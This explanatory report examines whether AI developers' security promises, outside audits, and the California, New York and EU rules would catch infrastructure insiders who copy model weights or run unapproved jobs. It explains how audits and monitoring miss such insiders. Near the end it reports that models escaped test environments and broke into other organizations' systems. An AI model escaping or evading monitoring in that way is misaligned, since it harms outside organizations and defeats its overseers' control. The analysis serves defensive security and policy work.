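Anthropic also does not see some approved uses. The US government runs versions of Claude in Amazon's classified clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor how these versions were used. Any record of unapproved use there would have to come from the government or Amazon.

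Suppliers' staff have already gained unauthorized access to models through ordinary software. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection system to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of the access and said that nobody had accessed any model weights.

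In a separate failure involving far more people, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months for all traffic from these labeling companies. The gap covered about 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people, whom only the labeling companies had vetted. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. These contractors were users with no access to servers, so the case is weak evidence about data center technicians. But it does show that a developer can lose track of a large group of suppliers' workers for most of a year, even in software it controls.

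### Goals for buildings and machines

On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to the goals in its public roadmap. It said both matter more as it builds its own data centers and rents more bare-metal servers. Platform security usually means the security of the machines themselves, including their firmware and how they start up.

As Anthropic takes over these duties from cloud providers, it will also employ more of the people who perform them. A technician at Anthropic's own site is clearly an "internal employee", or at least a contractor, so the argument about cloud staff won't arise there. But a technician with standing access to machines that hold weights would still fall outside ASL-3's scope, because they would count as a sophisticated insider.

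The two new areas belong to a larger list of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of that list by July 1, 2027. The company could meet that target and still leave some of the physical or platform work unfinished. It describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, rather than firm commitments. The public version omits details that could help attackers, though all full-time employees can read those details.

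Another goal, due by January 1, 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This comes closest to a defense against the people ASL-3 excludes. Its value against infrastructure insiders will depend on which records are included. If they cover only code changes, training jobs and requests to models, the search will mostly catch people who use the normal software. Catching infrastructure insiders would also require records of BMC sessions, storage reads, key releases and door access, some of which only the cloud providers have.

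The AI that searches the records could also help watch the administrators who keep them, if those administrators can't change its instructions or delete its alerts without someone else's consent.

The table separates what Anthropic has excluded from what it has left unclear, recommended or set as a goal.

| Subject | What Anthropic has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Its own administrators with access to weights | ASL-3 does not cover theft by them | Excluded |
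| Cloud providers' staff | Partners must have insider threat protections; no clear statement on whether their staff count as insiders | Unclear |
| Physical access to data centers | Earlier examples concern offices; a goal since October 2026 | Goal |
| Firmware and hypervisors | Not among the ten controls; platform security a goal since October 2026 | Probably part of a goal |
| Unapproved use by insiders | Industry-wide recommendation that extends to the chief executive; central records by January 2027 | Recommendation and goal |

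### Reading other developers' promises

Whom other developers' promises cover depends on who runs their machines. Google owns most of the infrastructure it uses for Gemini, so its hypervisor engineers and most of its technicians are its own employees. A promise by Google about "employees" would cover them without the need to define "insider," but it would not cover people who work for the third-party data centers that house some of its servers. Meta, which trained Llama 3 on clusters of its own design, is in a similar position.

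OpenAI said in 2023 that nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft had received its unreleased weights, which treats both companies as insiders. The statement was clear about everyone else, but it did not cover how many people at Microsoft could reach the weights or what stopped those people from copying them. Microsoft develops its own models and also hosts those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a pledge from Microsoft to protect "our models" might not apply to the other companies' weights on its servers.

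Public support for a technology is even weaker evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both endorsed confidential computing for accelerators in 2024, but that doesn't show that either company has deployed it.

The lack of an exclusion in a developer's policy is not enough reason to rank that developer above Anthropic. If the policy doesn't mention data center technicians, a general promise or another company policy may cover them, or nobody may have thought about them. Readers of Anthropic's footnote at least know which promise they don't have. If outsiders criticize only the companies that state their exclusions, other companies will have a reason to keep their wording vague.

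A developer could settle most of this by directly answering a few questions, without showing an attacker how to get in. It could state how many people, including suppliers' staff, are technically able to copy the weights of its most capable model, and how many could do so without a second person's consent. It could also say whether its promises cover a technician at a rented site and a chief executive who wants to run the model in secret.

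## What audits and laws check below the application

Such answers would still be the developer's own account of its controls. A control in a written policy may not work in the data center, as the NSA's unlocked server racks showed. Customers of AI companies rely mainly on two outside checks, SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, and California, New York and the European Union have added legal duties. The practical test of these checks and duties is whether they would detect an infrastructure insider who copied weights or ran an unapproved job.

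### What the auditors test

SOC 2 audits follow rules from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. A company's management describes a system, such as a business chatbot and the machines it runs on, and lists the controls that protect it. An accounting firm then gives its opinion. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges only whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists its tests and any failures.

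Management decides which products and sites belong to the system, which controls to list, and whether the audit covers only security or also subjects such as confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA's criteria are general. One requires a company to allow only authorized people physical access to places such as data centers and backup storage, but none mentions model weights.

To test a control like that, an auditor might take a sample of visits and check that somebody approved each one. *AICPA issues FAQs on SOC 2, SOC 3 engagements* (Tysiac) lists sampling among the topics in the AICPA's guidance for auditors. Sampling works well for detecting controls that fail often, but it is likely to miss a single theft. Suppose technicians made 5,000 visits to a machine room in a year and 10 of them were improper. An auditor who checked 25 visits at random would have about a 5 percent chance of picking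 at least one of the 10. A thief with a genuine repair ticket would pass even if sampled, because the auditor checks whether someone approved the visit, not what the technician did at the rack.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks, and states which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies. An independent certifier audits the company's management system, checks it again each year, and renews the certificate after three years. The certifier looks at real records, but the certificate doesn't include test results, so a reader learns less about any one control from it than from a Type 2 report.

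Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and an ISO 27001 certificate for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Its Trust Center also provides its certificate under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The public list doesn't show whether the audits covered Anthropic's training clusters or the storage for its unreleased models. An audit designed to reassure buyers of commercial products could leave those systems out.

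The SOC 2 reports are confidential. Anthropic's customers can request copies through its trust portal. AWS shares its report with customers under a confidentiality agreement and publishes only a shorter summary, called a SOC 3 report. The public therefore can't see which controls the auditors tested or which controls failed.

### Controls that a supplier runs

A developer that rents its machines can't show its auditor how the provider guards them. The AICPA (2022) lets management choose between two methods for handling such a provider. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that under the inclusive method, the auditor tests controls at both companies and gives one opinion covering both. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the provider's controls out of the examination. The audit firm Schellman suggests a carve-out when a company can't be sure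 that a provider, such as a data center host, will cooperate fully.

Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that a company that carves out a supplier must still describe what the supplier does and what types of controls it expects the supplier to have. For a cloud provider, these might include guarded doors and wiped drives. The auditor who writes the carved-out report hasn't tested these controls, so they are documented assumptions. The provider's own report in turn lists controls that customers are expected to run, such as closing the accounts of people who leave.

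The developer is supposed to check its assumptions by reading the provider's report. In an example from *Carved Out vs Inclusive Method*, by the compliance company Scytale, an AWS customer regularly obtains AWS's SOC 2 report and reviews the controls in it. The customer's auditor can then test whether it did the review. Schellman also advises looking for exceptions, cases where the provider's auditor found that a control had failed.

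Another type of AICPA audit, the cybersecurity risk management examination, makes it harder to leave suppliers out. Management is responsible for every control in its security program, including those a third party performs, and has to address all of them in its description. A developer could choose this examination to show that it had considered its provider's technicians, but the result would still depend on how closely the auditor could inspect the provider.

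### Who may open a server

Suppose a developer rents accelerators from a cloud company, which leases part of a building from a landlord. Someone who wants to know who may open the servers might have to read three reports:

1. The developer's report states that the cloud company is expected to restrict entry to its data centers. The developer's auditor tests only whether the developer reviewed the cloud company's report.
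2. The cloud company's auditor samples approvals for entry and checks that badges stop working when employees leave. If the cloud company carves out the landlord, this auditor doesn't test the landlord's controls.
3. The landlord's auditor tests the guards and the outer doors, but has no reason to examine what the cloud company's technicians do inside their own area.

All three auditors could give a favorable opinion without anyone checking who opened a particular server. A badge reader normally controls access to a room or cage, but a server's case may have no lock or alarm that any of the auditors tests. Google has sensors on some of its cases, but other providers may not.

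The chain can also break in several other places.

| Where | Why the control may go untested |
|---|---|
| AI-only cloud company | A young company may have only a Type 1 report, or a Type 2 report that leaves out its newest sites |
| Leased building | The landlord may have no report, or one that covers a different period |
| Firmware | The manufacturer is usually an ordinary vendor, so none of the three reports has to cover how it writes and signs updates |
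| New accelerators | The provider may have added them after the audit period, or may offer them through a service outside the report's scope |

An independent review can partly fill the gap in firmware.

Management's description can also omit the most important fact. Microsoft's security plan for the Defense Department, for example, left out the engineers in China. An auditor who tests every control in such a description can still miss a group of people with access.

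SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits are therefore unlikely to detect an infrastructure insider directly. Both can make detection more likely indirectly, because an auditor may find that nobody reads the storage logs or that former administrators still have accounts. They are less useful for detecting an unapproved job, since a standard audit doesn't compare the machines' activity with a list of approved work.

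A developer could ask for more, because SOC 2 rules allow an auditor to include additional criteria. The auditor could test the controls against the people best placed to get around them, by watching a storage administrator try to copy a harmless file as large as the weights and a cluster administrator try to start a job outside the scheduler. The report could state whether anyone noticed and how long it took.

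### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Those with revenue above $500 million must write, publish and comply with a framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

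This wording is broader than Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment because it covers both internal and external parties. An Anthropic storage administrator is plainly internal, and a cloud provider's technician is covered either way, so the dispute over who counts as an insider doesn't matter here. But the law only requires the developer to describe its practices, not to reach a particular level of security. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could admit to doing almost nothing and could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It also warns that, without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in flagrant cases.

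The phrase "modification or transfer" covers the theft of weights but not an unapproved job that leaves them unchanged and in place. A separate duty to assess catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models comes closer to covering such a job. A company could meet that duty by considering what a few insiders might do with a model in secret, but it could also focus on the risk of the model escaping control.

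SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) shows that unauthorized access to model weights or theft of them counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an administrator secretly sold a copy, the developer would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt. The developer would also have to discover the theft and connect it to the injury.

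Outsiders may learn little from the published frameworks because, according to the law firm ZwillGen, developers can redact their documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. A description of gaps in hypervisor or BMC security would be an obvious candidate for redaction. The law is most useful here after the fact, when officials or a whistleblower could compare what a company did with what it had promised.

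New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended law uses the same phrase about securing weights against internal or external parties and also covers risks from internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, but that lawmakers dropped the third-party audits required in earlier drafts. Without audits, the state probably won't detect an infrastructure insider whom the company has missed.

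The RAISE Act also places its duties on the developer, not the host. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company hosting only other companies' models is not a frontier developer. An AI-only cloud company would therefore have no direct duty under this law to control its hypervisor engineers or technicians. Any obligation would have to come from its contract with the developer.

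### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not a signatory, so it would have to show compliance another way.

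The security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has each developer set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The code doesn't fix a security level such as SL3, but the developer must take its models' capabilities into account. A developer might argue that a goal limited to insiders without access to the weights is enough, but the Commission could disagree, especially for a very capable model.

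The code then lists specific measures. The last column of the table gives inferences about their effect on an infrastructure insider.

| Subject | Measure in the code | Effect on an infrastructure insider |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A registry of every device and location that stores weights | Makes unregistered copies easier to recognize if someone searches for them |
| Storage | Encryption, with keys in a secure chip; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device | May expose a copy to a personal drive, but not one to a spare company server |
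| Running models | Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Can keep host administrators out of memory |
| Buildings | Entry only for required staff; regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices | Admits the technician, but may reveal a planted device |
| People | Background checks on employees and contractors who could reach the weights or the systems that control access | May exclude some risky applicants, but detects nothing afterward |
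| Monitoring | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices, with a team to respond | May catch a large copy or a strange job, unless the insider works beneath the detection software |

Of these laws and codes, only this one calls for protection at several of the layers beneath the application. Its background checks cover people who "might reasonably obtain" access to the weights, which could include a hypervisor engineer with no formal permission to read them. The protection lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it covers models that customers can use but can't download.

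Developers can avoid many of the measures. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why. The code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so a developer can decide that it isn't needed. The code also exempts any model less capable than one with public weights, such as Kimi K3, because stealing the exempted model would give an attacker little that isn't available for free.

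Developers show compliance largely through documents. Before selling a model, the developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its measures and how they meet the goal. The developer can omit details only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office may see gaps that the public cannot. Because the report is due when a model goes on the market, a model kept for internal use might not have one, even though the code still requires the company to protect it.

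Some of the code's measures require tests. Developers should frequently hire or assign people to attack their network and physical controls, and should test the integrity of their staff, possibly with a staged bribe. They need independent security reviews only if they lack the expertise themselves. The code largely lets developers choose what each test covers. A test of the office network would reveal little about the data center. Testing with a real technician's badge would provide good evidence about theft.

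None of the listed measures requires a company to check its machines' activity against its approved jobs. Detection software might flag an unapproved job, but senior insiders who can approve exceptions or who control the software have a good chance of avoiding detection. If the company discovers that somebody has stolen weights, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was injured. This is a much better reporting trigger than California's, though it also depends on the company noticing the breach.

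### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission first used the powers later that month, when it demanded information from some leading developers. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models' physical infrastructure as well as their networks, mainly to prevent people or AI from stealing the models. Companies must answer such requests and can be fined if they fail to answer a second one. With a good question about access beneath the application, the Commission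 could therefore get information that no public trust page contains.

The best-known cases so far concern AI agents rather than staff. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents that it considered insufficient. The office then sent formal requests. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not announced any finding about infrastructure insiders.

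The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. In these cases, the Commission may argue that a company failed to assess the risks of its internal research. If the narrower reading of the Act prevails, the Commission could find it harder to act over poor security on research clusters, even though they often hold readable copies of the weights.

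The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety, with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. These 40 can compare companies' answers and pursue inconsistencies, but they could hardly inspect every large data center regularly.

### American data center standards and export licenses

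The US government has no equivalent checklist for data center buildings. NIST's July 2026 draft left them to a companion effort. A draft recommendation can help a developer write a contract, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to inspect a server room.

Export licenses can come with stronger conditions. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a program that lets approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants have to describe their physical and digital security, and officials can review a site. The main aim, though, is to keep chips and computing power away from prohibited users. An inspector counting chips might discover that someone has removed an accelerator, but wouldn't learn that a storage administrator had copied a file.

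A January 2025 US Commerce Department rule set security conditions for storing certain model weights abroad. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.
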